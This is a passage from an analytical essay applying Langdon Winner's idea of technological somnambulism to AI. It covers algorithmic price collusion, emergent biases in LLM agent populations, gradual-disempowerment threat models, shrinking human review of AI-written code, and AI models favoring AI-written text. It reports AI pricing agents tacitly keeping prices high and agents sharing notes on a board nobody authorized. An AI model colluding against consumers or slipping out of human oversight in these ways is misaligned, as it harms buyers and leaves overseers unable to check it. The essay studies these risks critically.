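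The Justice Department argues that landlords can collude simply by adopting such a tool, without ever talking to one another. Courts disagree about how far this reasoning goes. The law firm Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a growing split between two federal appeals courts, one of which revived a case against casino hotels in Atlantic City. Koenig's *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that a judge in New Jersey let most of the state's claims against RealPage and its clients proceed because the state alleged that nearly all the landlords had largely handed over their pricing decisions.

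All these cases depend on something people did, such as sending private data to a shared service. If two gas stations use separate pricing programs that learn from each other's posted prices, their owners have done nothing comparable. Drivers may pay just as much, but a prosecutor would struggle to identify an agreement.

### Has anybody chosen the price?

Both programs optimize, but each chose only its own price, so neither chose the combination of two high prices. The columns of each program's table were "charge high" and "charge low", with no column for "both charge high". A company that owned both stations could compare all the combinations, see that two high prices earn the most in total, and choose them. Drivers would pay the same high prices whether the company or the two separate programs set them.

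Choosing an action is therefore different from choosing an aggregate. To choose an aggregate, an agent must be able to bring about more than one overall result and must compare those results to pick one. Every agent in a market can optimize perfectly without any of them doing this. In the example where both stations charge low prices, each makes the best choice for today, and both end up with less than they could have had.

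Fish and colleagues' pricing agents are a less clear case, because an agent that writes about avoiding a price war sets its own price partly to keep both prices high. But it controls only its own price, so the combined result also depends on a rival it can't instruct. A single service that set rents for most of a city's landlords, and whose developers trained it to increase the landlords' total income, would choose the combined result in the full sense.

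Someone may still be responsible for an outcome that nobody chose. A station owner may install pricing software after reading that margins rise when every local station has it. The owner has not chosen the town's gas prices, but those prices are, in Winner's phrase, "not not intended". A competition authority, unlike the owner, may be able to change prices across the whole town. If it knows about the prices and has the power to act but doesn't, it has chosen to leave them alone.

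### Conventions among AI agents

Groups of AI agents can also settle on shared habits. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each pair to pick names from a list. Both agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. The researchers showed each agent only its own recent encounters and did not tell it that it belonged to a larger group. The whole group still came to use one name.

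Some names also won much more often than chance would explain, even when the agents showed no preference for them in their first encounter. The bias appeared only after the agents built up different memories. For instance, an agent with no history might pick A or B equally often, while one that had succeeded once with each might pick A 60 percent of the time. Testing a new agent would not reveal this slight bias, but in a large group it could be enough to make A the usual winner.

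Testing each agent before release therefore does not guarantee how a group of them will behave. The bias comes partly from how each agent responds to a mixed memory, so a tester could in principle find it by giving a single agent many different memories, but in practice there are too many to try. If an agent remembers five encounters, and each side can pick any of ten names, there are 10 billion possible memories.

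Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) used a game with more at stake than the choice of a name. Agents could give up some of their resources so that another agent received twice that amount, and the most successful agents passed on their strategies to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became far more generous than groups of GPT-4o agents, and groups of the same model differed from one run to the next. Neither the researchers nor any agent had decided how generous a group would be.

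These experiments reward agents for coordinating, whereas agents in an office mostly work on separate tasks. Some evidence comes from outside such games. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared what they learned on a board that nobody had authorized. It would be more worrying if agents at different companies developed the same bias about, say, which job applicants look reliable. An applicant turned down by one company would then do no better at the next, even though no company had adopted a policy against them.

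### From markets to whole societies

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to entire societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people reasonably well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
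2. People keep these institutions in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need their labor, thinking, taxes and consent.
3. AI can replace much of this labor and thinking, and competition rewards organizations that make the replacement.
4. Institutions that need people less have weaker reasons to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
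5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence elections, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue will hesitate to regulate them.
6. These losses may eventually become impossible to reverse.

Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on the claim that institutions serve people because institutions need people. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Such governments tend to be less democratic, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument, because most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to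 retire, and that no country has yet tried to manage with hardly any workers.

Loudoun County, Virginia, is a small test of the argument that involves AI more directly. It has the world's largest concentration of data centers and gets a large share of its tax revenue from them. If the fourth and fifth steps are right, its government should be becoming less responsive to residents. But in March 2025, after many residents complained, the county board ended automatic approval for new data centers. Voting was enough to keep the board responsive, but the case tests only part of the argument because most residents still have jobs and pay taxes.

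The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe occurs when smaller harms, like manipulation, security breaches and economic disruption, weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Kasirzadeh's account differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues on what recovery would require, because a fragile society might repair its power grid or its news media as long as its people still have enough influence to demand it.

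Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, explained in a 2021 essay why correcting individual systems might not help. He described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue in much the same way whichever agents take part. In his main scenario, companies automate their management one after another because automated companies are faster and cheaper. These companies increasingly trade with each other, until together they use up resources that people need to live. A company that slows down to protect people loses business to one that doesn't. This resembles Dafoe's argument about selection between societies, but with companies replacing one another in years instead of generations.

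Critch's idea suggests testing whether a result survives when an agent is replaced. High prices often do not survive this change. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, replacing one language model with a Q-learning program removed most of the price increase, and in Germany a single station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising in a small market. The pressure to undercut competitors is much more robust, since any seller who wants more customers will feel it. That pressure lowers the price of gas, but in Critch's scenario it also drives companies to remove people from their decisions. The pricing evidence therefore shows that AI systems can produce a result that nobody chose, but not that such results are generally hard to disrupt.

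*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. This assumption is questionable because people who lose jobs and influence may strike, sue or vote for restrictions long before the process is complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* would reply that such resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

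No study appears to have tested the whole argument. Sharma and colleagues looked in conversations with Claude for people who had handed over their judgment, but did not examine whether institutions had become less responsive to them. Researchers could test the argument directly by following many local governments as their revenue shifts from wages to automated businesses, and checking whether spending and decisions still track what residents want.

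### The normal-technology reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the third step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. New methods may arrive quickly, but companies have to turn them into useful products, and customers have to reorganize their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took some forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

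Pricing software gives mixed evidence about how fast adoption happens. Most of the German adopters seem to have switched within one summer. But Fish and colleagues cite research showing that AI jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010, which is about as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Slow adoption gives people time to react, but it doesn't prevent drift. People in Sevettijärvi took nearly a decade to adopt the snowmobile, and American towns took longer to rebuild around the car. A gradual change can be harder to resist than a sudden one because no single year's change looks alarming.

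The point about control is a stronger objection, because people could keep some influence over organizations that need them to direct AI. How much they keep depends on how many of them are needed and whose interests they defend. If a port replaces 2,000 dockworkers with 50 supervisors, the supervisors may be able to halt trade by striking, but they could use that power to raise their own pay without helping the dockworkers who lost their jobs.

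### Could AI reduce drift?

Drift depends partly on ignorance of side effects, so AI that predicts them well could reduce drift. Good forecasts would ease Collingridge's dilemma by revealing harms while a technology is still easy to change. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish rivals for cutting prices. Fish and colleagues' experiments are already somewhat like this. They revealed a risk when only a few companies, including some airlines, had begun using generative AI for pricing.

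Better prediction can also weaken coordination directly. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker showed in a 2019 model that sellers who forecast demand more accurately may find it harder to keep prices high. When sellers expect an unusually busy week, they are more tempted to undercut each other because there are more customers to win.

But a forecast does not change anyone's incentives. Well-informed herders would still have needed snowmobiles to keep up with their neighbors, and a station owner who learns that pricing software raises margins has one more reason to buy it. Forecasts help most when they reach the people who stand to lose and those people can act together. Winner argued that the victims of drift can't organize because they don't know who they are. But if the Skolts had learned in 1963 that two-thirds of households would give up herding, every family would have had a reason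 to discuss the snowmobile, even without knowing which families would be affected. AI could also make it easier for people at risk to find one another, draft an agreement and check that everyone keeps it.

A forecaster would need detailed information about the systems involved. Bichler and colleagues found that prices could depend on how often an agent acts and on whether it sees a full price history or a summary, and outsiders seldom know these details. Companies also have a legal reason to keep them secret. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises against publishing anything about pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the publication as a signal to competitors. Authorities could require companies to disclose the details to them in confidence.

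## Do societies adopt technologies without deciding to?

Winner thought that modern societies had little wish to look at forecasts, even good ones. He took up McLuhan's word "somnambulism" near the end of *Autonomous Technology* (p. 324), where he compares new technologies to a constitution because people have to live under the terms of both. He writes that if the American founders had slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787, they would have treated constitutional questions much as we treat technological ones.

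Winner makes the case more fully in his 1983 essay. He begins with the astronaut John Glenn, who watched the continents pass beneath him in 1962 and felt he had seen it all before, because he had spent months in simulators. A society so committed to artificial experience seems to have thought surprisingly little about that commitment. The six-volume *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* had no entry for technology, and when Winner asked engineers for the founding principles of their field, they did not understand what he wanted.

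### Why people do not look

Winner attributes this neglect to three common beliefs (pp. 5–6). People have faith in progress, so they assume that new machines, techniques and chemicals lead to better lives, and they expect candidates for office to say so. They also separate making technology from using it, and believe that making it is the business of engineers and repairmen, while everyone else needs to know only what a thing is for. Finally, they think tools are neutral, so the only question is whether people use them well.

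Together, these beliefs leave nobody responsible for an important question. When a factory installs a robot, the engineers check that it works and the managers check that it raises output. Neither group has to ask how the robot changes what the remaining employees do all day and what they mean by work.

*Autonomous Technology* offers a more basic cause. Winner writes on page 315 that the point of an invention is to have something and be done with it. A person who turns on a tap wants water without having to understand reservoirs and pumps. Winner calls technology a "license to forget" and considers this the true source of people's passivity. If he is right, losing faith in progress would not be enough to end that passivity, since pessimists also want the tap to run without having to study it.

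### Forms of life

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that speaking is part of an activity, or "form of life". He objected to the view that language consists mainly of names for things, since people also use words to give orders, tell stories and guess riddles. Winner borrows the phrase "form of life" for technologies that have become so much a part of ordinary activities that people can hardly imagine life without them.

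His driver and pedestrian, whose dinner invitation failed, represent two such forms of life on the same street. The pedestrian can look in a shop window, chat with a passerby or pick a flower. The driver has to treat whatever is in the street as an obstacle, because the first rule of driving is not to hit anything. Both are using the street properly, and a study of the car's price, speed and safety would not record that they failed to greet each other.

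People can notice a form of life when they first encounter it. A student once told Winner that his term paper would be late because it had crashed. Winner thought the student meant that the argument had collapsed, but he had written the paper on a shared computer that had stopped working. Winner had to learn whether a computer failure was a fair excuse. Whoever bought the computer presumably did not consider its effect on the rules for late homework.

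This is why Winner dislikes the term "side effects". He thinks the habits and expectations a technology produces are its most important results, and that they form while people are still building it and learning to use it. Most of them, he says, are versions of old patterns. Parents who put a child in front of cartoons want some peace, as parents always have, although nobody who developed television meant it to be a babysitter.

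### Can technology assessment wake the sleeper?

Bennett (2021) points out in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* that Winner first attacked technology assessment in a 1972 essay. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the same year.

Besides speed, Winner objects in the later essay that assessors treat a technology as a cause that is already settled. Some study its effects after people have adopted it, which he compares to measuring the tread marks after a bulldozer has run us over. Others predict the effects but usually present them as certain, so that people can only prepare for them. In *Autonomous Technology* (p. 320), he adds that whether people use a technology at all matters far more than how they use it, while assessors and regulators mostly focus on how.

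Congress wanted the OTA to provide early indications of a technology's good and bad effects. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before it closed in 1995.

Parts of this record support Winner. A full OTA report could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after Congress had decided. A study for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that the OTA failed to identify problems that could arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact. Such interactions are the main source of what Winner calls drift.

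But a late assessment can still be useful. American employers had been giving lie-detector tests for decades when the OTA reviewed the scientific evidence in 1983. Members of Congress often cited its report in hearings, and in 1988 a federal law banned most private employers from using the tests. Employers could give up lie detectors fairly easily because they had built little else around them. Winner's bulldozer comparison fits the car better, because the car determined where people built their houses.

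The OTA also had a chance to assess a technology early. It studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against Soviet missiles that President Reagan proposed in 1983, while it was still mainly a research program. As Bunk recounts, the office warned that the plan's cost and ambition gave little assurance that it could protect the country. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, accused some of the staff of trying to discredit the program. The physicist and congressman Rush Holt later defended the report, saying it was clear that the technology would not work as claimed. Winner's criticism leaves out a political difficulty with early assessment, which is that the people with the most to lose from an unfavorable finding can still hope to overturn it.

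In 1995 a new Republican majority ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which was about $22 million a year. The office's opponents argued that other agencies did the same work. Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* adds that the office was vulnerable because its support came from the committees it served, not from ordinary members. Congress debated and voted for the closure, so it deliberately gave up one means of examining technology. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a larger office for this work.

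Winner (2021), in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, regrets the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but says that it was "never especially consequential". He recalls one of its meetings in Washington, where scholars spent a day discussing how much control people would have over information about them held in government and company computers. People from business sat in an outer ring, and their general attitude was that Congress should not limit companies' plans. In the same speech, he complains that Shoshana Zuboff's book on corporate surveillance came out in 2019, after the companies had become so powerful that a remedy was probably out of reach. Yet his account of the meeting shows that experts had discussed the issue much earlier but lacked the power to make anyone act on what they knew, which is a different problem from technological somnambulism.

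### People who refused knowingly

Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample to the idea that societies generally sleepwalk into new technologies. In CounterPunch's *The Myth of the Atomic Genie* (2021), a protester recalls being one of a couple of thousand people arrested in September 1981 at California's Diablo Canyon plant, which is close to an active earthquake fault. The plant opened despite the protests. Winner wrote about it in the last chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, but a critic in The New Atlantis objects that the book does not show how to make such a project politically impossible. The critic thinks someone still has to make a convincing case for limits on technology.

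Other opponents succeeded. Austrian voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in 1978, and the finished plant at Zwentendorf never opened. People have also accepted nuclear power knowingly. In 2022, after decades of argument, California's legislature voted to let the Diablo Canyon plant run until 2030, five years past its planned closure.

Genetically modified crops show that two societies can make opposite choices about the same technology. American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90 percent of their corn and soybean land. In recent years the European Union has allowed farmers to grow only one modified crop, a type of corn. In 2015 it gave national governments the right to ban even approved crops, and more than half of them used it. The refusal is incomplete, because European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soy.

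Some of the people who built new technologies also thought about what society was agreeing to. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had spent his career developing reactors and had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed *The Whale and the Reactor* in 1986. In *A Wake-Up Call for Technological Somnambulists*, he praised Winner as an artful social critic who asks questions that others avoid for fear of seeming too elementary, such as whether "appropriate technology" is really appropriate. Weinberg himself had written in 1972 that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering abundant energy in return for lasting vigilance over reactors and waste. Most American reactors had not yet opened, so the terms of at least one of Winner's social contracts were published before society had fully committed to it.

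Winner can reply that he wrote only that people "seldom" examine innovations. In these cases, opponents also know where to go and whom to persuade, because a reactor stands in one place and needs a license, and a modified seed needs official approval. Nobody had to approve the car's effect on greetings between neighbors. The cases of refusal therefore limit his claim more than they refute it. Sleepwalking is most likely when a technology spreads through many small purchases and needs no official approval.

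### Do purchases count as decisions?

An economist might object that all those small purchases are decisions. People bought televisions because they wanted them, and anyone who regrets it can switch the set off. Winner accepts this only "in a trivial sense" (p. 12). A family that turns off its television still lives among people who talk about last night's programs at work and at school.

A person deciding whether to buy a technology also faces a different choice from a community deciding whether to adopt it. Suppose 1,000 commuters share a road. With no cars on it, the bus takes 35 minutes and a car would take 20. Each car adds 2.4 seconds to everyone's trip, including the bus passengers'. A commuter saves 15 minutes by driving, however many others drive, so all 1,000 buy cars. Together the cars add 40 minutes, and the drive now takes an hour. Each buyer chose correctly, since the bus would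 take 75 minutes in the same traffic. But if the commuters had decided together beforehand whether everyone would drive or take the bus, they would have compared a 60-minute trip with a 35-minute one.

One of Winner's own cases has the same structure. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass and saved growers $5 to $7 a ton, which is at most about a third of a cent per pound. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Shoppers were only choosing a can of food when they bought the tomatoes, and had no way to say at the checkout whether they wanted the small farms to survive.

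People might still have voted for the harvester. Many might have preferred cheaper food, and many commuters like having a car at the weekend. Winner can show that purchases don't settle what people would choose collectively, but he cannot assume that he knows what they would choose.

### When it is reasonable not to look

Leaving most techniques unexamined may also be sensible. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. On this view, Winner's license to forget is one of the main benefits of technology. A surgeon who had to think about how the hospital makes its steam would have less attention for the patient.

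Winner concedes part of this, saying on page 17 that some innovations are more or less harmless and that many change life only in trivial ways. He wants people to ask questions in advance when a technology involves both a large investment and a substantial change in what they do.

The rule would have caught nuclear power, but it works less well for technologies that start small. Nobody applying it to the single snowmobile near Sevettijärvi in 1961 would have called a meeting. A community could instead agree to reconsider a technology once a certain share of households had bought it. This would take little attention, and in Sevettijärvi it might have prompted a discussion while most families still had their herds.

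### Three ways of not deciding

Winner's metaphor covers several situations that call for different remedies:

1. People do not know. They lack information about what a technology will do, or even that they are using it.
2. People do not attend. The information is available, but nobody considers what it means for the way they live.
3. People know but cannot stop alone. They may dislike where the technology is leading, but anyone who refuses it pays a price and changes almost nothing.

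Only people in the second condition are sleepwalking in the ordinary sense. The first Skolt buyers were mostly in the first condition, because nobody could have told them how their reindeer would react. Herders who bought machines a few years later, after the reindeer had grown wild, were in the third. The commuters are also in the third, since they may understand their traffic perfectly and still have to drive. Better information helps people in the first condition, a chance for discussion helps those in the second, and those in the third need a way to hold one another to an agreement.

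### The public and AI

In an announcement for one of Winner's lectures, the Tech Policy Lab (2021) wrote that decades of enthusiasm for digital devices have made society "largely passive" about how companies shape new technologies. Surveys since then suggest that Americans have lost much of that enthusiasm, at least for AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, while only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

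People who give these answers have noticed that something is happening to them, so the third condition describes them better than the second. A person can decline to use a chatbot but can't stop an employer from screening job applications with AI. Surveys may exaggerate how much people care, though, because telling Gallup that development should be slower requires no sacrifice. It would be stronger evidence if concern about AI led people to vote against candidates they otherwise liked or give up useful services.

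People also adopt technologies without knowing it. Gallup found in late 2024 that nearly all Americans had used at least one of six common kinds of product with AI features, such as weather apps and shopping sites, in the previous week, but nearly two-thirds did not realize it. These people can hardly have consented to the AI. Whether this matters depends on the product. A better rain forecast is probably one of Winner's harmless innovations, but a feed or shop that learns what its customers can be led to want is not.

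### Firms and AI

Firms are harder to classify. Census Bureau figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Most firms were still not using it, so they do not appear to be rushing to adopt it. Some may have examined AI and decided against it, while others may never have considered it, and the figures do not separate the two groups.

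McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Some large companies seem to be expanding their use of AI before it has passed even the narrow test of profit that Winner complained about.

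Inattention is one explanation. A manager who adds agents because every competitor has them, and never asks what they will do to the staff's skills or judgment, is sleepwalking in Winner's sense. Another manager may be making a reasonable bet that the profits will come later, as they did with electric motors, or may fear that the company will lose customers if it waits, which is the third condition. One could distinguish these cases by asking managers, before they install a system, what result would lead them to remove it. A manager who is making a bet should have an answer, one who is trapped by competition should be able to name the competitor, and one who can do neither has probably not thought about the decision.

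### Developers and AI

The leading AI developers cannot claim ignorance or inattention. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on other companies and governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

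By their own account, then, these developers are in the third condition. The account deserves some suspicion, because a company that says it cannot stop alone has an excuse for carrying on, and OpenAI did pause some of its training by itself in 2026. But any of the 1,000 commuters can also take the bus, losing 15 minutes and saving everyone else 2.4 seconds. Similarly, a single developer can stop its own work at some sacrifice, but it cannot make the others stop, and not all of them want to. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

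On September 29 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It resembles a promise by the commuters to take the bus, with an inspector who can see who is driving but cannot fine anyone. This might be enough if each commuter would gladly keep the promise and only fears that the others are cheating, but not if most of them would rather drive whatever the others do, as in the example. A company could show which kind of commuter it is by supporting a binding limit on every developer while it is ahead and has the most to lose from one.

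## Can people still examine and undo what they have handed to AI systems?

The outside auditor in the White House accord can do the job only if people inside each company still know what its AI systems are doing and can change it, and the same is true of any institution that uses AI. If nobody examines what those systems decide, technological somnambulism becomes literal, because the institution acts without anyone being aware of what it is doing.

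### More output than people can review

Software companies offer some of the best measurements of how far this has gone, because they record each step of their work. Programmers submit each change to the code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in ten months. The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored.

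The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on 39 percent of pull requests before the change and 21 percent after it.

These percentages don't show that people were reviewing more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

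It is unclear how much harm this did. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. They also commented slightly more on AI-authored changes than on similar ones, so they don't seem to have trusted AI blindly. But programmers reverse only the faults they notice, and He and colleagues could not measure whether the code had become harder to maintain. They also chose a company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so most companies have probably not gone as far in using AI.

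Toward the end of the study, the company began using AI to review some changes and approving them automatically. When AI had also written the change, no person evaluated it, which is close to literal somnambulism. Managers chose this arrangement and can end it, but they would not learn from their own target that they should, because it counted merged pull requests regardless of who had reviewed them.

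In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects academic publishing to go the same way, with AI eventually both writing and reviewing papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. This prediction assumes that editors will keep accepting unlimited submissions, but a conference could limit how many papers each author may send.

### Accepting the answer

People can also look at AI output without examining it, and researchers test for this by planting mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let some of them consult a chatbot they had secretly set to be right or wrong. Accuracy among people who could consult the chatbot was 25 percentage points higher than among those who had no chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

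Training does not seem to stop people from relying on faulty AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored about 85 percent on a set of diagnoses, while those who received advice with errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent.

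AI systems make fewer mistakes in ordinary use than in these experiments, so the average harm should be smaller. But people who rarely find mistakes have less reason to keep checking.

### Do AI systems prefer what AI has written?

An institution may also ask an AI system to make the comparison itself. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They showed each pair in both orders. The table shows how often language models and people chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

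| Item | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Models generally preferred the AI-written descriptions more strongly than people did, which suggests that better writing does not fully explain the models' choices. In answer to critics, *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) adds that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, so the human texts were not careless work. The comparison between people and models is still rough, because only 13 people took part and the models are now old. The difference also did not appear in every test, since people and models chose the film descriptions written by GPT-3.5 about equally often.

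If current models share this preference, an AI purchasing agent would favor suppliers that pay for AI writing, even though nobody at the institution chose this policy. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* cites a report that models also favor AI-related options when they give advice. That would matter if an institution asked an AI system whether to buy more AI.

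Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed almost 22,000 of the choices and found no clear sign that each model recognizes and favors its own prose. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance, and a difference of 5 points would very probably have shown up.

This is a problem for an institution that hopes to check one company's model with another's. Because the models share a preference, the second will tend to repeat the first one's choice, whereas it would correct the first if each model favored only itself. Removing the sales prose and giving the model a plain list of each product's features might help. Żatuchin mentions related research in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own work by a third to a half.

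Anthropic's measure of its own dependence on AI raises a similar problem. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It noted that its own models made the ratings behind this estimate. Nobody can tell from the figure alone whether these models rate Claude's part too high or too low. Anthropic could find out by having its researchers rate a random sample of projects without seeing the models' ratings.

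### Losing the skill to check

Those researchers could do this only if they still understood the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to doctors' skill at finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, at four Polish medical centers. The centers introduced software that helps detect adenomas, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

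According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred in the second period. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

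The patients in the two periods may have differed, since the researchers did not assign them at random. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. For instance, the doctors did more colonoscopies in total after the software arrived, so they may have been more tired.

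*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, searched the medical literature and found direct evidence of such a loss of skill only in the Polish study. A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, addresses the same question but is not an exact replication, because it counts patients with polyps of at least 5 millimeters instead of confirmed adenomas.

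AI may improve beginners' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors after their training and found better results among those who had learned with AI. These findings are compatible, since software that points out a growth might teach a beginner what to look for but allow an expert to stop looking. Both studies are too small to be conclusive.

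If the loss is real, it makes the software harder to give up. The software's advantage over unassisted doctors would grow partly because the doctors had become worse, just as the snowmobile's advantage over skis grew as the reindeer became wilder.

### Technology as legislation

Winner discusses remedies in the last pages of *Autonomous Technology*, beginning with reformers who think technology requires legislation. They try to predict its risks, calculate its costs and distribute both fairly. Winner thinks technology "in a true sense *is* legislation" (p. 323), because it shapes how people live and work, as a law does. For example, a company that lets software approve changes to its product has made a rule about who may alter it, even if no policy document mentions that rule.

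If technologies work like laws, people can ask which ones suit the society they want. Winner suggests on pages 326 and 327 that the people who will live with a technology should help to design it, that nonexperts should be able to understand it, and that it should be easy to change. He would also rank technologies lower the more dependent they make people. Language models do badly on understanding, since even their developers cannot fully explain the models' answers. They do better on ease of change, because a company can replace one model with another in an afternoon, although replacing the habits and procedures that employees have built around the old model takes much longer.

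Winner presents these rules with some reluctance and admits that they sound utopian. On page 328 he says that people who wanted a different kind of technology would not know how to proceed, so he proposes a way to find out.

### Luddism as epistemology

In what Winner calls "epistemological Luddism," a group agrees in advance to give up a technology for a while, observes what its members miss, and then decides whether to take it back and on what terms (pp. 331–332). An institution could likewise disconnect an important part of its operations. Winner expects this to cause confusion, which he would treat as evidence of what the institution depends on. The name combines epistemology, the study of how people know things, with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Winner's method does not destroy machines, but he credits the Luddites with asking two good questions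 about a new machine, whether it improved the product and whether it improved the work.

Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, quotes an interview in which Winner suggests disconnecting for "a week, a month or so". Winner also asked his students to go without a technology they relied on for one week and write down what happened. Nordmann argues that public discussion of technology does not guarantee that anyone will learn from it, and that people first need an experience that disturbs their habits. This is plausible, but he gives no results from the students' trials, so it is unclear whether any of them lived differently afterward. Winner later turned to institutions as well, and Bennett explains that he proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment with panels of ordinary citizens.

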